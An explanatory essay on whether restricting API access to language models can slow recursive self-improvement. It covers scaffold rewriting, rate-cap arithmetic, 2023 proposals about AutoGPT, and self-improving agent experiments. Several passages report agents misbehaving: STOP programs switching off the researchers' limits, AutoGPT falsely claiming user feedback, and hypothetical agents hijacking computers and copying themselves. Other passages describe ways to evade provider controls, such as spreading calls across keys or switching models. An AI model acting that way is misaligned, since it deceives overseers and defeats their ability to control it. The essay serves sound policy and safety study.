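# Restricting API access to language models as a safeguard against self-improvement

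## Model APIs, scaffolds and the case for restricting access

Most people who use a large language model reach it on computers that belong to a provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than running their own copy. Their programs connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The provider can meter, filter or cut off this access. Since 2023, some people worried about the risks of AI have proposed using this control to keep AI systems from improving themselves. OpenAI made GPT-4, then its most capable model, available through an API in March of that year. Programmers soon built software, such as AutoGPT, that ran the model in a loop, and forum posts such as *Risks from GPT-4 Byproduct of Recursively Optimizing AIs* discussed where this might lead.

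Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then carry out the next round of improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, a point the company said it had not reached. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term far more broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loosest definitions would cover almost any technology in history. The definition matters for access restrictions because, under a broad one, every programmer who uses a model to write AI software is already taking part in recursive self-improvement, and a provider could hardly forbid that without turning away many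 ordinary customers.

### What an API call carries

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the traffic for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding program that runs on the user's own machine. Each request contains credentials, instructions for the model, a list of tools the model may ask the program to use, and the conversation so far. The provider's server arranges the instructions, tools and conversation into a prompt, adds a system message that only the provider controls, runs the model and streams the answer back. Codex resends the conversation with each request because it does not rely on the server to remember earlier ones. One request can therefore give the provider a good deal of context about the work in progress.

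The user controls the instructions, most of the tools and whether to call the model again, but the provider controls the model and can refuse to answer.

Unlike API customers, anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, can run it or train it further without asking a provider, given enough hardware. A laboratory's staff also work with its own models, including ones it has not released. They may send requests over much the same kind of connection as customers do, but the company that would have to refuse them is their employer. A rule that limits only customers would not affect this internal work, which can be substantial. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026.

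### A bug, a scaffold and an edit

A single API call only returns text. To get work done, somebody has to write a program around the model that supplies the prompts, keeps a memory, runs the tools and decides when to call the model again. That program is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. An agent is a model inside such a program, pursuing a goal over many steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes the same distinction, counting a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory but not when someone calls it once.

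Suppose a shop's website crashes whenever a customer opens the page of a product with no ratings. The owner types "fix the crash on new product pages", and the scaffold sends this to the model in a first call. The model returns a request to run the site's tests. The scaffold runs them on the owner's machine, where one fails with a division by zero, and adds the result to the conversation. The second call returns a request to open the file that averages the ratings. The third returns a one-line edit that shows "no ratings yet" when the number of ratings is zero, and the scaffold writes it to disk. The fourth returns a request to run the tests again, and they now pass. The fifth returns a short message to the owner with no tool request, which ends the loop.

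An agent with permission to edit the ratings file may also have permission to edit its own scaffold files. Codex, for instance, can read its instructions from a file on the user's machine. After a few jobs like this one, the agent might add an instruction to that file to run the failing test before opening anything else. It might also write a small tool that finds the tests for a given file and add it to the tool list. The next job would then start with the modified scaffold.

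Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put the distinction in symbols. An agent at time $t$ is a pair,

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold: its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Repairing the website changes neither. Rewriting the instruction file changes $\Sigma$ and leaves $\theta$ as it was, and because the change outlasts the task, Ren and colleagues count it as self-improvement. The forum essay *Scaffolded LLMs* argues that this route is easier than the other one because a scaffold comes in separate, readable parts. An agent that set out to change its own weights would first have to work out what the numbers do. The essay calls its own argument speculative, but the point about readability holds for any program that keeps its instructions in plain text.

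### What each kind of improvement needs

Improving a scaffold takes a model to call, a machine to run the code, and a test that can tell a better scaffold from a worse one. It needs no training run, so the money goes on model calls instead. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that one agent program of the time used about 80 times as much computing per problem as plain prompting. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Far more people can afford to run such an agent than to train such a model, even at 80 times the running cost of plain prompting. Ren and colleagues add that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to undo than changes to a model, though they depend more on the setting for which the agent made them.

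Improving a model means producing new weights. This takes data, engineers to write and run the training code, researchers to choose and interpret experiments, and large amounts of computing for both the experiments and the training. A customer with only API access cannot change the provider's model, except through any fine-tuning service (extra training on a narrow task) the provider sells. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that edits its scaffold until the gains level off and then updates the model's weights. The second step is possible only because the weights are open to training.

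A customer can still use an API to help build another model. The provider's model can write training code, suggest experiments or supply answers for the new model to learn from. API calls are only one of several inputs to that work, so a customer who lost access would lose a capable assistant but could keep training the new model in its data centre. The case for restricting access is strongest when someone is improving a scaffold around the provider's model, because that work depends almost entirely on the calls.

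### The argument in steps

1. Each round of improvement needs many model calls. The premise is that gains come from search, from trying changes and keeping the ones that test well, and that no shortcut finds them in a handful of calls. The evidence comes from ordinary work. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in answering one message. When Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set a GPT-4 agent a phishing exercise, the attempt ran to more than a hundred actions. An agent comparing two scaffolds would have to complete whole batches of tasks under each.

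2. Those calls pass through the provider. The premise is that the agent has no good enough substitute, whether a rival's API or a model whose weights it can run itself. Codex's own design shows how little the switch may take, since its user can point it at any server that accepts the same form of request. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, which catalogues ways to restrict a model after its release, concede that such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models.

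3. The provider can see, price, slow, refuse or end the calls. Nobody doubts the power itself. The premise is that the provider knows where to apply it. A request to tidy up a prompt file reads much the same whether the file belongs to a customer-service bot or to the agent doing the tidying, and one project can spread its requests over several accounts.

4. So the provider can slow or stop the process. This last step assumes that the provider is willing, and that losing access really does halt the work. O'Brien and colleagues expect reluctance: a company that cuts off customers risks money, reputation and lawsuits, and may lose ground to competitors who take less care. The improved scaffold, meanwhile, stays on the user's disk after the account closes, ready for another model.

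The case for restricting access depends mostly on the premises that no equally good model is available elsewhere and that the provider can recognize attempts at self-improvement. If there is such a model, the provider can block only one of several sources. The recognition problem is more tractable, because a provider that cannot tell what requests are for can still cap everyone's. But the cap would restrict all heavy users, nearly all of whom are using the model for purposes other than self-improvement.

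### Four things a restriction can limit

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available tools into five categories: restrictions on users, on frequency of access, on the model's features and on its uses, and, as a last resort, full shutdown. For self-improvement, asking what a restriction limits is more useful, because each limit requires the provider to know something different.

| What it limits | Example | What the provider must know |
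|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Blocking an account, or admitting only approved customers | Who the customer is, and who stands behind the customer |
| For what purpose | Banning a use, with a classifier (a smaller system that flags forbidden requests) to enforce the ban | What the work is for |
| How much | A rate limit, such as a maximum number of prompts per hour | The number of requests from each account |
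| Whether software may make calls with no person approving them | Requiring a person's approval before an agent continues | Whether a person is present at the other end |

Approval is the hardest of these to check remotely. In Codex, the user's program adds text to the request telling the model when to stop and ask the user, and anyone can download and change that program's source code. The provider can read these rules but can't tell whether a person is there to respond. Kinniment and colleagues had people review many of their agents' risky actions before the scaffold carried them out, but those reviewers worked for the researchers and had direct access to the scaffold. A provider that wants the same assurance when strangers run the scaffold has to act indirectly, for example by withholding tools or limiting how many steps a model can take in a row.

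Developers can also combine restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a Company A that raises its hourly cap on prompts. Agents like AutoGPT, which used to stall a few minutes into every hour, become usable, and a market for them develops. Journalists and the company's own staff then learn that some of these agents are running a destabilisation campaign and stealing trade secrets. The company restores the cap to slow the agents but exempts approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

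### What a cap on calls does

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. An agent improves its scaffold in rounds, and each round needs 60,000 calls. The first round raises its score on some test by 10 points, and every later round gains 0.6 times as much as the one before: 6 points, then 3.6, and so on. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$10 \times \frac{1 - 0.6^n}{1 - 0.6},$$

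which approaches 25 points and never passes it.

| Rounds completed | Total gain | Time at 1,000 calls an hour | Time at 10,000 calls an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| 2 | 16 points | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 5 | 23.1 points | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
| 10 | 24.8 points | 25 days | 2.5 days |

The tighter cap makes ten rounds take 25 days instead of 2.5. The gains in the second column are the same under either cap because the formula does not include the rate limit, so a cap delays reaching the ceiling but does not lower it.

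The delay is useful only if the provider acts during it. If the provider takes five days to notice the pattern and close the account, an agent will have gained 16 points under the tighter cap and practically all 25 under the looser one.

The assumption that the agent makes all 60,000 calls in every round, however long they take, is questionable. An agent with a deadline might test fewer changes and find smaller improvements. Cunningham and colleagues consider a related possibility for AI research as a whole. If better models need ever more computing to turn their ability into discoveries, a shortage of computing reduces how much each better model contributes. A cap on calls would then make the gains smaller as well as delay them.

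If the ratio between rounds is 1 or more, the score has no ceiling. At exactly 1, every round adds 10 points. After 25 days the agent under the tighter cap has gained 100 points and the agent under the looser cap 1,000, and the gap keeps widening. At 1.1, the gain per round doubles roughly every seven rounds, which takes about 18 days under the tighter cap and less than two under the looser one. In both cases, the agent under the tighter cap still takes ten times as long to reach any given score.

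A fixed cap could also become less effective as agents improve. If each improved agent needed a fifth fewer calls for its round than its predecessor, any number of rounds would fit within a total of 300,000 calls, which would take twelve and a half days at the tighter cap.

Whether real AI development has a ratio above or below 1 is an empirical question, and economists measure something slightly different. Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic progress that follows a 1% change in the level already reached. With no growth in human labour or training compute, progress speeds up if the elasticity is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Slowing progress can still continue indefinitely, so an elasticity below 1 does not imply a ceiling like the 25 points in the example.

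Their rough calculation from September 2026 puts AI development below the threshold at which progress would sustain its own acceleration. To reach it, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of what models can do, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been increasing. The estimate is based on reported speed-ups among AI engineers, and a cap on customers' API calls would not affect those who work inside the laboratories.

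## The 2023 proposals to close or police the GPT-4 API

Nearly three years before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI argued that an API was safer than publishing a model's weights. It had released an earlier model, GPT-2, in stages, and later recounted that it published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. With GPT-3, it sold access instead. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons in its announcement: the revenue would pay for research, smaller businesses could use a model too large for them to run, and the company could respond to misuse by changing who had access, which it could not do once the weights were public.

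Under the strict early controls, OpenAI had to review each application before it could go live, asking how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it. The company was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and it listed keeping a human in the loop among the ways to make an application safer. It named dangers such as spam, harassment and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), but did not mention programs that improve themselves.

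Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) turned this practice into a general policy. Under structured access, a developer keeps the model on its own computers, restricts how people use it, and stops them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around the restrictions. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presented this as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become apparent only once they are irreversible. Under structured access, a developer that discovers serious harm can still withdraw the model. Shevlane also noted that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to allow, and suggested handing those decisions to a neutral third party.

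Structured access protects the model from tampering. The programs that alarmed people in spring 2023 added abilities in code that ran on the user's own computer, without tampering with GPT-4.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30, 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, followed with BabyAGI on April 2. Nakajima set out to build a company run entirely by GPT-4, then realized that his program worked better as a general assistant, according to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out that both projects called existing models in an endless loop, without training any. Sequoia Capital reported that more than 100,000 GitHub users had starred AutoGPT by April 21.

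The user gives BabyAGI an objective and a first task, and the script then runs in a loop. It sends the first task on its list to the model, stores the result in a database that serves as memory, prompts the model for new tasks based on that result, sorts the list by priority and begins again. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) reproduces the project's own description of this loop. Nakajima's first version only produced text. Other developers soon wrote versions that could act on the internet, and AutoGPT could search the web and write and run code.

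This loop rewrites the task list but leaves the program's prompts and control code alone, so it is not yet scaffold improvement. Some programmers went further. The forum post on the risks of GPT-4's recursively optimizing "byproducts" described one program that tried and failed to write and run better versions of its own code. Another, given the goal of making better coding plugins, wrote itself a general tool for sending web requests.

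Avram Piltch tested AutoGPT and BabyAGI for Tom's Hardware in *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*. AutoGPT took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a three-page website for a fictional company. Although he had told it that the company collected no user data, it wrote a privacy policy listing data the company might collect. On another job, it reported that it had revised a tutorial based on feedback from test users, though it had no way of contacting any. BabyAGI, asked for five tutorials, kept replacing its task list and starting again at number one until he stopped it. A developer told Fast Company Middle East that his agent became distracted by shoelaces while researching waterproof shoes. People did find some uses for these programs, and Kahn mentions sales prospecting, preparing for podcasts, and testing and debugging software.

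Unlike BabyAGI, which required no approval, AutoGPT by default required the user to approve each step, but the user could approve the next hundred steps with one short command.

### Six options for OpenAI and governments

An organizer of an AI safety group in Wisconsin wrote the forum post after seeing such programs on Twitter. In a note added after early feedback, the organizer clarified that they did not expect these agents to cause an intelligence explosion. They worried that a laboratory could handle its own model carefully and still have no control over what strangers built around it. The post offered six options without committing to any.

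The harshest proposal was to keep the most powerful models off the API so that nobody outside the laboratories could build agents around them. This would work only if every company with a comparable model held it back, and customers would lose the models for all their other work. The author expected the benefit to last about a year, until somebody published an open model as strong as GPT-4. Even then, agents built outside the laboratories would be weaker than ones built on GPT-5 or GPT-6.

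The post gave more support to checking customers and their code. OpenAI might run a background check on each customer's identity and attitudes to AI. The customer would then submit all the code they meant to use with GPT-4, and AI models would scan it for dangerous agents before it ran. The post predicted that people would submit harmless snippets and hide the rest. This is a serious problem because OpenAI can't tell from an API request what program sent it. The post's solution was to make customers work inside software that OpenAI controlled, instead of giving them a key to use as they liked. That would make hiding code much harder, but it would also remove most of what programmers valued about the API.

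OpenAI's 2020 reviews were a precedent for these proposals. AutoGPT would probably have done badly in such a review, because it was highly open-ended and could run for a hundred steps unsupervised. By the time Piltch tested it, anyone could get a free API key with a few dollars of starting credit.

Another option was to detect recursion from the traffic. A program that calls GPT-4 in a loop makes far more calls than a person typing questions, and the author thought the jump in volume "should be a clear marker". People could avoid detection by spreading the calls over several keys, so OpenAI would also have to limit each person to one key. It evidently didn't enforce such a limit in 2023, since Piltch mentions receiving free credit on two accounts.

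Even with one key per person, a jump in volume is weak evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider has a million accounts and 100 of them run self-improving agents. A volume threshold catches 90 of those and also flags 1% of everyone else, which is 9,999 accounts. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a self-improving agent is then

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

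The threshold would have to flag only one ordinary account in 10,000, while still catching the same 90 agents, for a flagged account to have roughly even odds of being an agent. The provider could use volume to choose which accounts to look at more closely, but it would be a poor reason to ban anyone.

The post also suggested searching GitHub, Twitter and forums for people showing off their programs, and training AI systems to recognize dangerous agents. The author's main doubt about all of this was that detection might come too late if the stakes were high, though OpenAI could ban the account if they were low. The author therefore thought it was better to start by checking code before it ran.

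The fourth option was to train the model to notice when someone was using it to build a self-improving program, and then either refuse the request or flag the account. The author thought this feasible because laboratories had already taught models to handle sensitive topics through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to favor the kind they prefer. But only raters who understood both AI and programming could tell whether code was dangerous, and their time is expensive. Open models would not have this training. The model, like the provider, would also struggle to tell what an ordinary-looking request was for.

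The remaining options were persuasion and government oversight. The author thought better public discussion of the risks was worth attempting but unlikely to change enough minds. A large government oversight program might work, but the author considered it politically unpopular, disliked the kind of world it would create, and wanted to keep it as a last resort. The author did not specify what such a program would inspect or forbid.

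### The API as an off switch

Seth Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, expected much more from these programs. He thought a loop that breaks goals into subtasks, checks its progress and remembers past steps would greatly increase the model's effective intelligence. He predicted an internet full of such agents within a year. Someone had already made ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with instructions to destroy humanity. Herd thought it was too stupid to get far but likely to improve with every new model and every better loop. He concluded that the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, including breaking all encryption, which goes well beyond policing one company's customers. He also saw an advantage in agents whose goals and reasoning are in English, because people can read what they are doing.

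One commenter found the API somewhat reassuring. A future AutoGPT might hack into a supercomputer in pursuit of some other goal, and might even obtain more API keys and start copies of itself. But every copy would still need OpenAI's model, so OpenAI could stop them all by refusing their calls, unless the agent took control of OpenAI's own systems. An agent running on an open-weight model has no such "stop button" and could go on copying itself unnoticed. The commenter therefore expected the first disaster caused by an API agent to be survivable, and perhaps frightening enough for governments to agree on limits on training larger models.

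Someone replied by asking whether anyone could identify AutoGPT as the culprit. Unless OpenAI could trace the break-in to particular accounts, it would have to cut off every user to stop the agent. The example also depends on there being no good open-weight model, because an agent that had just taken over a supercomputer could run one there.

A later forum essay, *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, proposed restricting closed-loop systems, whoever ran the model. In control theory, an open-loop system acts without regard to its results, while a closed-loop system feeds its results back in and can adjust. The essay argued that an open-loop AI needs somebody else to improve it, which gives a person the chance to object. It suggested a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI systems that improve themselves or train other AI systems.

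The essay then listed problems with its own proposal. No real system is completely open-loop, and open-loop systems can also become dangerous as people improve them. Connecting two open-loop systems can create a closed one. A system can also be open at one level and closed at another, such as a language model whose weights stay fixed but whose memory changes its behavior. And a closed-loop system might pass for an open one until it was beyond control. BabyAGI illustrates the difficulty with levels. GPT-4 answering a single prompt is close to open-loop, but a few lines of code on somebody's laptop can close the loop without the provider's involvement.

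The essay still included a guess that a moratorium would make people "20% safer", but didn't derive the number. A commenter objected that factories had used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that a broad rule would also cover self-driving cars and even some ovens. Another proposed counting a loop as closed only if some evaluation of the results is fed back as input. This narrower definition fits the danger better because it would exempt a chatbot that only rereads its earlier answers but still cover an agent that tests changes to its scaffold and keeps the best ones.

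### Objections and replies

The most common objection in 2023 was that the agents were too weak to be worth restricting. Several commenters on Herd's post had tried them and found that they wandered off the task. One argued that this counted against the whole approach, because if GPT-4 could pursue long goals, even a crude loop should bring that ability out. Another disagreed, having spent a lot of time getting ChatGPT to run games of Dungeons & Dragons. The games had become much better when the commenter simply summarized the conversation whenever it grew too long and started a new one from the summary. If such a small change to the scaffold matters that much, AutoGPT's failures are weak evidence of what the same model could do with a better scaffold.

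Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was a large bill, though he could easily imagine agents becoming difficult to control. The forum post described the tendency of loops to go wrong as somewhat reassuring, but predicted that people would fix it. The agents' weakness was therefore a good argument against emergency measures in April 2023, but a poorer one against building the means to restrict access later, because identity checks and monitoring take time to set up.

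Open models were also likely to catch up. The post itself predicted one near GPT-4's level within one to two years, and Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that agents might eventually run on free models as capable as GPT-4. The reply was that a delay of a year or two was still worth having, and that closed models would have advanced further by then. Withholding a model would therefore delay agents of a given strength but have little effect on whether they eventually appear.

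The checks would also be intrusive. A company's code may contain trade secrets, and OpenAI could be a competitor as well as a supplier. Asking programmers about their beliefs before giving them an API key would shut some people out for their opinions. The post's author expected an outcry from open-source programmers but thought customers would accept the checks because demand for GPT-4 was so high. That is plausible while one company's model is much better than the rest. Once a rival offers a similar model without the checks, customers have a reason to switch, especially those with something to hide.

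Code inspection would also catch people who study the danger. *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* describes how Barnes's team tested whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The team wrote a little code to turn the model into an agent, which is roughly what Richards and Nakajima had done. A provider that banned such code would have to make exceptions for testers and decide who qualified.

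Paul Christiano questioned whether slowing down work on agents would help at all. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, published on July 31, 2023, he argued that ARC Evals, a testing group he had helped set up, should publish more of what it learned about agents. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, cheap improvements would pile up unused as what he called "dry tinder". When agents later became profitable, investment would surge and performance would jump, with stronger models inside the scaffolds. Finding some of those improvements early would leave fewer to be made during the surge.

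He put rough numbers on this. If work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now, he guessed, it slows later progress by half a day, because somebody has already made the easy improvements. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. Write $r$ for the days regained later and $v$ for the value of a later day relative to a day now. The net effect of the speed-up, measured in present days, is

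$$r v - 1.$$

With his guesses of $r = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the result is zero. If a later day is worth four times as much, which is closer to his view of policy work, the speed-up gains one day. If $r$ is zero, it loses a day regardless of $v$. Christiano was therefore ambivalent. He thought the net effect of better agents was probably positive, partly because people can follow an agent's steps more easily than the workings of one huge model. But he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a safety measure.

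Christiano's argument was about publishing information, and applying it to API restrictions needs some care. A provider that blocked agents for two years and then gave in would produce the kind of jump he feared, but one that kept the block in place would not, at least until an open model let everyone build agents anyway. A commenter on his post doubted the part about readable steps, expecting developers to train models on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which would put the agent's skill into the weights, where nobody can read it. In that case, early work on scaffolds would do less to reduce a later jump.

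### How the predictions had turned out by 2026

The forecast about open models was about right. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, 22 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and by then OpenAI's best models were much more capable than GPT-4. Withholding GPT-4 would have gained roughly the year or two that the forum post had estimated. Open models have continued to trail closed ones.

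Coding agents such as Codex still run a model in a loop with tools, much as AutoGPT did, and by May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. People who took AutoGPT's failures as evidence against the whole approach were therefore wrong. Whether Christiano or his commenter was closer to the truth is less clear. Laboratories do train models on long tasks with tools, as the commenter expected, but they also run them in scaffolds whose instructions and actions people can read. Nobody can check whether the early work on agents prevented a larger jump later, because that depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had blocked AutoGPT.

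OpenAI did not close its API to agents, and it went on to sell access to models much stronger than GPT-4. Providers now run classifiers on some kinds of traffic, which is a milder form of the proposal to inspect requests. Detection by call volume has become less useful. In April 2023, a program that called GPT-4 hundreds of times for one instruction stood out, but a customer's coding agent may now make that many calls to fix a bug.

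## Experiments in which an agent rewrites its own scaffold

Programs that tried to rewrite their own code mostly failed in the spring of 2023, but by October *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) described one that worked. The team wrote a short program that called GPT-4 to improve other programs, then ran it on its own source code. Researchers have since done the same with full coding agents, in several cases doubling an agent's score on programming tests without changing the model. How much these results support restricting API access depends on how many calls the runs needed and whether another model would have worked as well.

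### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman and colleagues define an improver $I$ as a program that takes a scoring function $u$, a first solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution that ought to score higher:

$$s' = I(u, s, L).$$

The first improver, written by hand, prompts the model for several better versions of the solution, scores each one and returns the best.

An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself as long as something scores it. The score is the average result of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks $D$:

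$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L)).$$

One round of STOP then goes as follows.

1. The current improver sends its own source code to GPT-4, with a description of $\hat{u}$, and asks for better versions.
2. It runs each candidate on the tasks. The candidate makes its own calls to GPT-4 while it works.
3. It averages the scores of the solutions that each candidate produced.
4. The candidate with the highest average becomes the improver for the next round.

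Most of the calls come from testing candidates. One version of the scoring code allows 25 evaluations, each on five copies of the task, with five model calls per copy and up to five answers per call. The maximum is therefore 3,125 answers, which is consistent with the roughly 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round that Zelikman and colleagues report for their main experiment.

The task in that experiment was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each string of ten bits has a label indicating whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong. A program receives 100 labelled strings and has two seconds to predict the labels of 20 more. The researchers chose this task partly because solutions to better-known problems are widely available online.

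With GPT-4, the handwritten improver scored 61%, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from the fourth round on five other problems without further tuning, and it beat the handwritten one on all of them. On 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a variant of the quadratic assignment problem, which involves matching facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. GPT-4 had written several standard search methods, most often beam search, which keeps a handful of the best attempts and works on each. Some of the generated programs also ignored or switched off limits the researchers had built into the test.

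With weaker models, the improver mostly got worse. Only 12% of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 started at 65%, above GPT-4, whose more ambitious solutions often ran out of time, so a low starting score doesn't explain the difference. GPT-3.5's ideas were reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. For example, it might propose changing random strings in a few lines, which often did no damage to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver. A broken improver that returned its input unchanged could then win the round, which stopped progress. Mixtral, an open-weight model, made mostly harmless edits, such as adding documentation, and its performance declined more slowly. Zelikman and colleagues thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model of the time. So in 2023, OpenAI could probably have stopped this kind of experiment by refusing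 the API calls.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can write such a proof for a typical change to a language-model agent. A new search tool, for example, might help one model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a programming test. The system it describes, the DGM, also keeps an archive of earlier agents, so that changes that look poor at first can still lead to better agents later.

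The archive begins with one deliberately simple agent, which has a fixed model and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other can only view or overwrite whole files. Creating each new agent takes five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then writes up one general improvement in the form of a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers file on a software project.
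3. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on its own code. The result is the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

The choice of parent favors agents that score well and have few children. For an agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the weight is

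$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and the chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose an archive holds three agents. One has solved half its tasks and already has four children, another has solved 40% and has none, and the last has solved 20% and has none. Their chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The system will usually try the promising agent that nobody has built on yet, and it never rules out the weak one.

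Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects. On a version that people had checked for solvability, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. For this benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks while Claude still edited the scaffold. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop is expected when a search picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, because the top score is partly due to luck.

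The agents changed their code in ways a competent programmer might. They modified the file tool so that it could show selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose between them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents but were still useful starting points for later changes.

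To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version most informative about recursive self-improvement still searches for better agents, but the starting agent makes every edit. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, so ordinary search accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained in the full run, and at most 11 came from better agents making better edits. The true number may be lower, because the full run cost about $22,000 and this version about $10,000, and the extra spending could explain some of the difference. However, 51% of the child agents in the full run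 could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit, which is separate evidence that the recursion had an effect.

The SWE-bench run took two weeks. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and roughly 41 of the 80 children were tested on that many, which comes to more than $14,000. Testing agents therefore cost much more than rewriting them. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5. Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini on Polyglot because it was faster and let them avoid Claude's rate limits. Rate limits did affect this self-improvement experiment, but the researchers got around them by sending the test calls to another company.

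### Choosing which agent to edit

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, published a simpler system, SICA, at about the same time. It also keeps an archive but always gives the next edit to the best agent so far. "Best" includes being cheap and fast:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

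where $p$ is the benchmark score, $c$ the cost per problem in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. An agent that runs out of time on a problem loses half its marks for it.

SICA ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for hard reasoning. Over 15 rounds and about $7,000 of API calls, its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 51%. It peaked at 53% in round 14, just after a drop from 44% to 27%. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the score from a single round is unreliable, but a rise of 34 points is far too large to be noise. It is less clear what the rise means, because Robeyns and colleagues allowed five minutes per problem and attribute much of the early improvement to faster file editing. An agent that works faster has improved, but it may not be able to solve any problem that the old one couldn't have solved in ten minutes.

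Both systems use an agent's own score to judge whether it is worth editing, which can mislead because an agent that is good at fixing bugs may be poor at improving agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), released later in 2025, instead pools the passes and failures of an agent and all its descendants. This group is called a clade, an idea Ren and colleagues trace to the biologist Julian Huxley. Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tasks, and its descendants 15 of 60. Agent B has passed 9 of 20, and its descendants 33 of 60. A has the better score of its own, but its clade has passed 34% of its tasks and B's has passed 53%, so HGM would edit B more often. HGM picks agents at random, with odds weighted by the evidence, so those with few results still have some chance of being chosen.

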